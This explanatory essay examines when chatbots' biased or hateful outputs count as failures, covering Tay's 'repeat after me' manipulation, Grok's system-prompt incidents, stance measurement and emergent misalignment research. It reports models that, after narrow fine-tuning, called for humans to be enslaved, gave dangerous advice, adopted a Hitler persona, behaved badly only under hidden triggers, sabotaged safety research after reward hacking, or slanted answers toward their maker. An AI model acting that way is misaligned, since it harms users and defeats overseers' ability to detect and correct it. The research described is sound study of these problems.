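# When an AI System's Unpopular or Biased Views Count as a Failure, and How Human Speakers Are Judged by Comparison

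## What counts as a view, a bias and a failure

Chatbots sometimes produce statements that are racist, partisan or just unpopular. Most now run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then train further to answer questions. People tend to call a chatbot's offensive or one-sided answer a malfunction, but when a person says the same thing, they call that person wrong, rude or entitled to an opinion. Whether this difference makes sense depends on what the answer shows about the system, which standard it breaches and who set that standard.

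The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to entertain, had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, and learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day it had praised Hitler, professed hatred of Jews and called the Moon landings a hoax. It had also denied the Holocaust, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer already targeted by online harassment. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets. Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours, and a second attempt a week later also ended quickly.

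Users needed little skill to bring this about. Tay had a "repeat after me" game, in which it posted whatever a user typed. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* followed one user who first tried to draw out an antisemitic remark through ordinary conversation. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the user switched to the game and got the remark. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and others joined in. According to BuzzFeed's sources at Microsoft, the company had filtered some vulgarity but had not prepared for people who set out to corrupt the bot. In August 2026, users apparently used the same trick to get xAI's chatbot Grok to post offensive claims, by having it repeat text from their profiles, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

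Microsoft described the fault in engineering terms. Its first statement treated the posts as a by-product of learning that needed "some adjustments". A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised on 25 March for tweets that he said did not reflect the company or "how we designed Tay", and wrote that attackers had exploited a vulnerability. Critics also used engineering terms, but to blame Microsoft. One critic whom Neff and Nagy quote described a bot that people can teach to be racist as a design flaw on Microsoft's part.

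Headlines called Tay a racist and a neo-Nazi, but much of the blame went to others. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim of the people it talked to, while others saw it as a threat and a sign of technology out of control. On Neff and Nagy's reading, the first group blamed people's weak morals and the second blamed a lack of human control over the technology. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said the racism was not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) gives a philosophical reason for not blaming the bot, arguing that responsibility presupposes agency and rationality and so cannot attach directly to a bot. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not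 tool building*, likewise called moral agency a "strict and minuscule subset of agency", meaning that very few of the things that act can answer for what they do.

A simpler reason to distinguish Tay's posts from a bigot's opinions, which requires no theory of agency, is that a bigot's opinions persist from one conversation to the next. Tay declined to make a remark and then posted it because a game required it, and Microsoft's similar bots in China and Japan had produced nothing of the kind.

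For the purpose of judging a model, a *view* is a stable tendency to affirm a claim or take a side across different wordings and settings. This definition leaves open whether the tendency amounts to belief. Researchers test for views by asking repeatedly, since a single screenshot is weak evidence of a view. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic as its average stance over many prompts. They put 50 questions on each of 11 topics to a model, drew five answers to each question, and had another model rate every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, were stricter about wording. They used 239 policy statements in 72 versions each, including paraphrases, negations and reversals, and sampled 30 answers to every version, or 2,160 answers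 per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means the model takes the same side almost every time, and a score near 0 means it wavers.

### Where a model's leanings come from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in raw text, much of it from the web, so it becomes likely to produce opinions that are common in that text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the datasets behind three openly documented model families. Most documents were not political, and only about 5 per cent of the raw training text took a side. Among the documents that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88. This correlation is strong but covers few issues, and Ceron and colleagues do not call it causal, since they did not alter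 the data to see whether the models' stances would change.

Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example questions with good answers to imitate. In preference training, human raters, or another model that applies written principles, pick the better of two answers, and the model is trained to make answers like it more likely. The examples can carry a political stance that nobody chose. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with an older chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on synthetic everyday instructions, it became no more neutral and 15 points more supportive of immigration. Preference training afterwards changed little, because the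 preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets took nearly the same stance. It did shift the model's stance when the researchers built pairs whose answers differed in stance.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They took multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups (Democrats and Republicans, for instance) have different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then counted the questions on which the trained model matched each group:

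agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that matched a 70 per cent mixture would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly overshot the majority's share under all five training sequences, so they expressed the minority opinion less often than it appeared in the examples. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set restored equal agreement from any starting point, but a common form of preference training on a balanced set changed the model little. These were small models answering survey questions, and the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

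Researchers seem to disagree about which training stage matters most. In the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow throughout training, the model already leaned in its final direction before any post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues, also from a single model, that alignment training is shallow and leaves partisan structure intact. Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values. These results can be reconciled, because the fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way as the raw text but more strongly, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Post-training therefore did not push against the model's existing lean. Bhatia's and Liu's experiments show what can happen when it does push against that lean.

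After training, the developer can still steer the model with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In July 2025 xAI added a line telling Grok that it need not avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that there was good evidence for them. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI removed the line, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

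The last influence on what a system says is the user's own words, which Tay relied on most. Musk at first blamed these for Grok's behaviour too, writing that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. After investigating, xAI blamed a faulty code update. On 12 July, the technology site Maginative reported, Musk complained that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. All three explanations came within a week. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it aggregates had all likely played a role, which is probably the fairest reading of the public evidence.

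### Opinions, falsehoods, hate and discrimination

Complaints about chatbots often group together outputs that have little in common. "The state should confiscate all inheritances" is an unpopular opinion. Most people reject it, but no fact refutes it and it degrades nobody. "The Moon landings were a hoax" is a false claim, however many people believe it. "Men commit most murders" is a true statement that some people would rather not hear. "Arabs out of France" is a hateful remark. "Application declined" is a discriminatory decision if a system returns it for an applicant with a foreign-sounding name but accepts another whose file is otherwise identical. A filter for offensive language would miss that decision because it contains no offensive words.

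The hardest line to draw is between a hateful remark and an unpopular opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* gives four ways to define hate speech, taken from the legal scholar Robert Post: by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the words it uses, or its attack on people's dignity as social equals. A definition based on words would not cover "Arabs out of France", because it contains no slur. A definition based on ideas would, but it may also cover "Only French nationals should occupy France", a milder version of much the same idea that many people would find odious and many would not. Definitions based on dignity have a similar problem with contentious political speech. A remark can also be a discriminatory act in its own right. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan compares some hate speech to a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel, which sets a rule more than it reports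 one.

Only some utterances can be judged by whether they are true. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) explains this with a classification from the philosophy of language. An assertion such as "It's raining" is true or false, whereas a directive, such as advice to seek therapy, is good or bad depending on whether it suits the listener's needs and serves an end that the listener has reason to pursue.

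Google's search summaries produced an example in August 2026. Tangermann and Christian (2026) report in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that when they typed that they were alone with an African, the summary advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. Searches that named Indians and several other nationalities brought similar advice. Nobody had tricked the system, and the advice contained no statement that a fact-checker could mark as false. The advice was at fault because it treated a person's origin as a reason for alarm.

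### Three senses of bias

That fault is *social bias*, which means treating or describing a group of people unfairly worse than other groups. This definition depends on comparing groups, so a summary that told everyone to lock the door against everyone would not be biased against Africans, even though it would be useless.

*Political slant* means favouring one side of a contested political question. A model can have a political slant without treating any group of people worse than another, for example by favouring a carbon tax in every answer.

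*Statistical bias* is a technical notion with no moral content. It is a consistent error in one direction, the gap between what a method yields on average and the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

Ceron and colleagues' classifier made a lopsided error that nobody would call prejudice. On a test set of news articles, it recognised 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the ones it missed as neutral. Their count of left-leaning text may be too low as a result.

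A model that reproduces prejudiced text has no statistical bias relative to that text but a good deal of social bias. The overshoot that Liu and colleagues measured is a statistical bias relative to the training mixture, whichever group it favours. A promise to "remove the bias" from a model is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of bias and what it is measured against. Ceron and colleagues use "stance" rather than "bias" for a model's opinions because people often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. They also do not think an even balance of all opinions is the right goal, since it would have to include defences of Nazism.

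### Four standards of failure

Calling an output a failure means that it falls short of some standard, but people seldom say which one. The standard of truth applies to assertions. The standard of *specification* is everything the developer has said about how the model should behave, including written principles, instructions for raters and system prompts. The standard of harm concerns what the output does to people. Some harms follow later, such as fear or withdrawal from public life. McGowan argues that speech can also be a harm in itself, when it ranks a group as inferior.

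Legitimacy is a test of the norm rather than the sentence, and it depends on who set the norm, by what right, and whether the people it affects had any say in it. Post proposes using a society's prevailing norms to separate contentious speech from outrageous speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a minority with little influence on those norms would then have no part in deciding what counts as civil.

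The sentence "Men commit most murders" can be true and harmless yet break a developer's rule against generalising about the sexes. Users may then question the developer's right to make that rule.

Tay's Moon landing tweet failed the standard of truth, and its insult to Quinn failed the standard of harm, whether or not the insult was true. Specification is harder to apply than Lee's apology suggests, because the "repeat after me" game did exactly what its programmers had built it to do, even though the result was not what Microsoft wanted. A specification is useful as a standard only if it records what the developer wanted as well as what the developer built.

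Before blaming a human speaker, people normally ask whether she meant what she said or was joking, quoting or reading aloud, whether she knew or could have known better, whom she hurt, and whether she was entitled to say it. For example, they correct a child who repeats a slur but blame an adult who uses it knowingly. The question about hurt applies to a chatbot with little change, since an insult can hurt its target whether or not anyone meant it. The questions about meaning and knowledge are harder to apply, and experiments on blame suggest that people answer them differently for machines. The question about entitlement changes most. A citizen may hold an opinion simply because it is hers, but a product has no such entitlement of its own, although the company that sells it may claim one.

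## Finding out what an objectionable answer shows about the model

When a person makes an ugly remark, a listener can ask whether she meant it. A tester can ask a chatbot too, but the reply is just more generated text and may be no more reliable than the remark. However, the tester can also ask the chatbot the original question hundreds of times, in fresh conversations with no memory of the earlier ones, and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a person.

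An objectionable answer has four possible explanations. It may be a chance slip, because a language model picks each word partly at random and occasionally produces an unlikely answer. It may belong to a role that the user or the system prompt asked for. It may express the model's own view. Or it may be a sign of a defect that also affects how the model answers and acts on unrelated subjects.

The easiest explanation to check is that the model was playing a role, provided that the tester has the whole conversation and, ideally, the system prompt. If the user asked for a villain's speech, the tester removes that request and asks the question plainly. If the hostility disappears, it belonged to the role. A model can also take on a role without being explicitly asked. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that a model keeps playing whatever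 character the conversation has built up so far, so a user can steer it into an unpleasant role without meaning to. A tester who has only a screenshot of the last exchange can't rule this out.

### Repeating and rewording the question

Suppose a screenshot shows a chatbot agreeing that the state should confiscate all inheritances. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A tester writes the claim in ten wordings, some of them reversed, so that a model that agrees with everything does not look committed. The tester sends each wording 20 times. In the first round the model has to choose "agree" or "disagree". In the second it answers freely, and a rater sorts each answer as for the claim, against it or neither. Each wording then gets a score:

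score = (answers for the claim − answers against it) ÷ 20

The scores run from −1 to 1, as in Ceron and colleagues' study. The model's consistency score is the average over the ten wordings, and its margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

margin = 2.26 × standard deviation of the ten scores ÷ √10

Under forced choice, the model supports the claim in 180 of 200 answers (20, 19, 18, 20, 17, 19, 16, 20, 18 and 13 across the ten wordings). The average score is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.22 and a margin of 0.16. In the open round, 40 answers support the claim, 40 oppose it and 120 do neither. The average is 0.00, with a margin of 0.23 because some wordings produce more support and others more opposition. So the model supports the claim when it has to choose, but its free answers favor neither side on average.

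The margin depends on the spread between wordings because 20 answers to the same wording share its quirks. A tester who treated all 200 forced answers as independent would get a margin of 0.08, half the proper size. Other results would allow other conclusions:

| Forced choice | Open answers | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.00 ± 0.23 | The model takes this side only when it has to choose |
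| 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | A stable leaning, at least in this setting |
| −0.98 ± 0.03 | −0.90 ± 0.06 | The model leans the other way, and the screenshot shows a slip |
| −0.80 ± 0.45 | −0.72 ± 0.41 | If one wording brings nearly all the support, something in that wording causes it |

An average score near zero can mean that the model always stays neutral or that it flips between the two sides. Checking the share of "neither" answers shows which.

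Two hundred answers are also far too few to find rare slips. If a model gives a hateful answer once in 1,000 times, a tester who takes 200 samples will miss it about 82 per cent of the time, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Calling an answer a slip explains where it came from but doesn't excuse it, because rare slips still matter in a popular product. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, told Qureshi (2026) that a one-in-a-thousand chance of badly misaligned behaviour would affect a lot of people if a billion use the system every month.

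### Forced answers, open answers and the setting

Early studies of chatbots' opinions mostly relied on forced choice. Researchers gave models questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four permitted answers, none of them neutral. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had used this test on language models, 10 of which pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to only about three quarters of the statements, and four gave none. In 95 of 100 unusable answers they read, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

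Röttger and colleagues then had two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements under multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. This one-sided pattern suggests that at least one of the formats influenced the answers. Small changes in wording also affected them. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

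These models are long out of date, but claims about a model's opinions should still be limited, as the researchers advised, to the kind of use that the test imitates. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test because models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. That is a good reason to think forced answers are not random. But such questionnaires also tend to force a choice, so their agreement doesn't show what a model writes when it can answer freely.

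More recent tests repeatedly ask a model to choose between two things. The results are steadier, and some researchers have concluded that models have settled preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models faced the same choices in five settings: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which is more democratic and which has "cooler people", with 20 repetitions in each setting. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant shift in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons.

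The researchers also reworded the instructions and varied the randomness of the answers for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the setting produced significant shifts in 37 per cent of comparisons, rewording in 10 per cent and randomness in 5 per cent, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. A tester who only repeats and rewords a question will therefore miss the effect of setting, the largest source of variation.

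In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose between 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money, nuclear war and the shutdown of an AI. The broad ranking was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The sum of money that a model's choices equated with a human life varied between settings by a median factor of 1.89. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three settings. The result would therefore look alarming if the model were tested only on the school essay, and reassuring if it were tested only on a news article.

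The researchers could not tell whether the models' preferences shifted or only their predictions of what a reader of each kind of text would expect. They also worked only in English. In a side experiment with free writing by nine models, the differences in emotional tone and apparent personality were real but tiny, so a large shift in forced choices need not mean a large shift in prose.

When the setting stays the same, current chatbots give much steadier answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Each configuration did this through its ordinary consumer interface twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Two answers from the same configuration on the same day had opposite signs in less than 1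 per cent of cases for the Claude models and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. Answers from consecutive days differed somewhat more, most likely because the order of the items changed daily.

Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that shifted the judgments and left little or no trace in the interface. On five days, for example, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores. If a company cannot reproduce the answer in last week's screenshot, that does not show the answer was a slip, because the system may have changed since. Testers need to record both the date and the wording, and repeat the test on several days.

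### What the model does

Some of a model's leanings never appear as opinions. Evans told Qureshi about an experiment in which his team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, the company that makes it, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI instead. A tester couldn't detect this leaning from a single answer, only by comparing answers to requests that differ in a detail that shouldn't matter. Researchers use the same method to find discrimination between otherwise identical job applications.

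The same method suits the inheritance example. The tester can have the model summarise a debate on inheritance tax, draft a budget or mark two equally good student essays that take opposite sides. If the summary is fair and the marks are equal, the leaning shows only when someone asks for the model's opinion. If the marks differ, the leaning affects people who never asked for it. A model that declines to give any opinion could still mark the essays unequally, so neutral answers are weak evidence that a model will treat both sides fairly in other tasks.

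### Whether a model believes what it says

A stable leaning is a pattern in a model's outputs. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything that produces such a pattern should be called a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think the place to look is inside the model. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity and tries to work out which sentences the model treats as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such an internal marking of truth must meet before it counts as belief-like, each of them a matter of degree:

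- *Accuracy*: the marking is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know, such as that Paris is in France.
- *Coherence*: it survives rephrasing and respects logic, so that a sentence and its negation do not both come out true.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the marking and seeing whether the answers get worse. If they flip the marking for "umbrellas help keep people dry", for instance, a model that had recommended an umbrella might recommend a newspaper.

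The evidence so far is mixed. One probe scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had apparently picked up something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences. Other researchers found that the internal direction separating true from false statements can differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

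Opinions are harder to test because researchers can check accuracy only where everyone knows the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from the test for that reason. To find out what a model believes about confiscating inheritances, a researcher would have to build a probe on settled facts and trust that it also works on opinions. That requires uniformity, which the evidence has already put in doubt.

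Shanahan and colleagues reject literal talk of belief and describe a chatbot as playing a role. On their account, the underlying model is a simulator that can produce endlessly many characters. It keeps a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. When a chatbot takes that person's place and the user regenerates its final answer, it sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it never had a particular object in mind. They likewise argue that users who trick a chatbot into being abusive have not uncovered its real self, since "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the underlying model.

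This account includes a test for why a model says something false. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when the user regenerates them. If it is playing an honest character who is misinformed, its answers will stay much the same. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may stay the same within one conversation but change with what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that sells overpriced cars and misleads each buyer about whatever that buyer admits to not knowing, such as a car's age or mileage. A tester could expose it by posing as two buyers who admit to not knowing different things.

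Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

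Röttger and colleagues offer a different reply to the role-play account. They argue that developers train commercial chatbots towards a default character, so it makes sense to ask what that character's opinions are. The models they tested fell between having one stable persona and having an open range of them. They gave the same answer to some statements however they were asked, while their answers to others seemed random. Shanahan and colleagues partly concede the point. They write about models before such training and say its effect on their metaphor is unclear.

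The role-play account also limits what Herrmann and Levinstein's project could show. A model might track the truth internally and still speak for a character who says the opposite. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive people would do it better if its own beliefs were true. So even a successful probe would not settle whether a hateful remark expressed the model's own belief or that of a character it was playing.

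The dispute doesn't change the tests, because repeating a question, rewording it and changing the setting measure what people will encounter. It does affect what a tester looks for next. On the role-play account, the tester looks for whatever in the prompt or the training produced the character. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, the tester also has reason to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. Their example is a model that interviews job candidates, uses race in its recommendations and justifies them on other grounds. The dispute matters least for assessing harm. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role.

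### Emergent misalignment

An unpleasant character can also appear without any user asking for it, as a side effect of training on something else. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole the user had not asked for, and gave no warning.

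The examples contained no hateful or anti-human remarks, but the model trained on them produced some. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked the model for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs are inherently superior to humans and that "Humans should be enslaved by AI." The same model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

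Most of the model's answers remained normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that about 20 per cent were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team selected for their interesting results. The fairer estimate is 6 per cent, from 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Two comparisons help to identify the cause. A model that Betley's team trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause misalignment. The team also found no misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so insecure code was not enough on its own. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant slipping insecure code to a user who had not asked for it. The result also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards. *Activation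 Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open questions get worse.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect is not limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Each set caused broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the effect cannot simply be the loss of that training.

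Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after the bad training. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the bad behaviour declined. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

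Evans gave Qureshi an explanation that fits these results, though he stressed that nobody has a full one. The text that models learn from contains many generally malicious characters but few that would sabotage code and otherwise be kind and honest, so training on sabotage tends to pull the model towards the malicious type. In another of his team's experiments, the training data consisted of 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, that together fitted Hitler. Each fact was harmless and would have passed a filter that checks training examples one at a time. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political attitudes, although the team had carefully kept politics out of the data.

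Later studies have qualified these findings. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models only two, both very large, became misaligned in both of their training runs. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun. The misalignment appeared late in training, and by stopping earlier the researchers could usually avoid it and keep, on average, 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicts how badly it will answer that question afterwards, so the starting model matters as well as the bad examples.

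The consistency test is complicated by the fact that a wider defect can make a model's answers inconsistent, so a tester who repeats only the offending question may mistake the defect for a chance slip. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters, ten times for each item. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent before training and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Its answers also became less consistent. For 109 of 3,000 pairs of character and item, repeated ratings differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with two pairs after training on secure code.

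### Defects that appear only in some contexts

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues give reason to doubt that such repairs are complete. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, under 0.4 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a piece of Python, 22 per cent of the answers were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in training. Models trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones also passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from programming.

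The trigger can be quite harmless. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model's answers were fine when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The educational comparison from the original experiment had the same weakness. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that the team trained on those examples, became misaligned when the test questions mentioned educational purposes. Early stopping may have a similar weakness, since one of the two large models that Schreiber and Goldstein had kept aligned by stopping training early behaved like the fully trained version under hostile prompts.

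Changing the setting can therefore help testers find hidden defects as well as measure how widely a view appears. A tester who has seen one hateful answer should repeat unrelated questions in settings with the same format, subject and system prompt as the original, because a hidden defect is most likely to reappear there.

### An offensive remark as a symptom

These experiments support treating an objectionable remark as evidence about the model even when the remark itself does little harm. A line about enslaving humans hurts nobody when only one amused researcher sees it, but the training that produced it also produced dangerous medical advice, so the line is a reason to examine what else the model does. More realistic training can have similar effects. Anthropic found that models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, by getting a high mark without doing the work, can become broadly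 misaligned. Evans told Qureshi that one of these models tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic's researchers had it work on a real codebase. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up this finding at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but saw misalignment so rarely that they could say little about one proposed remedy.

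How much a single remark proves depends on how often sound models make such remarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a wider defect, that a defective model gives a hateful answer to 6 per cent of neutral questions, and that a sound model does so once in 1,000. After one hateful answer to a neutral question, the probability that the model is defective is

0.01 × 0.06 ÷ (0.01 × 0.06 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.38

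That probability is far above the initial 1 per cent but still below one half. If sound models give hateful answers once in 100 times, it falls to 0.06. A second hateful answer, to an unrelated neutral question, would raise the original figure to about 0.97, provided that a sound model's slips are independent of one another. This is why asking unrelated questions is more informative than repeating the first one. Evaluators also have to rule out beforehand that the model was playing a role, since a sound model will produce hateful text quite often if users ask for it.

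A hostile answer is much better evidence that a model will behave harmfully elsewhere than an unpopular one is. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. None of these experiments found that a model with an unusual opinion on inheritance tax is more likely to poison a recipe. Such an opinion can come from the ordinary mix of views in the training data.

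Ordinary training also has side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models towards one value at a time, from empathy to deception, and found that other values changed too, sometimes including contrasting ones. Training towards positive values made the models safer, and training towards any of the values made their language sound more human and more flattering. An unexpected trait is therefore a reason to test for others, but not to presume that they will be sinister.

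Conversely, a model that never says anything offensive may still have a serious defect. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests of conduct, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.

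## Checking the answer against what the model was meant to do

The developer may have intended a model's stable leaning, so the tester compares the answer with the developer's specification. Anthropic says it publishes its own document partly because doing so "lets people understand which of Claude's behaviors are intended versus unintended". Such documents describe intended behavior, not current behavior. OpenAI (2025) concedes in the 27 October edition of its Model Spec that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the text. Mismatches between answers and the specification are therefore common, and they count as failures by this one standard whether or not anyone objects to the answers.

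### How a developer's wishes reach the model

A written principle, such as "treat opposed political views with equal care", affects a model only once the developer turns it into training data or an instruction. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's first method for doing this, the model answered a question, criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model replaced human raters, using the principles to choose between answers, and Anthropic used those choices for preference training. Claude now also uses the constitution to write many kinds of training material. On political questions, Anthropic rewards answers that show the traits it wants, including equal depth and rigour towards different viewpoints, and reinforces those traits with the system prompt.

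Where human raters make the choices, developers write guidelines for them. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. The scores are fitted so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

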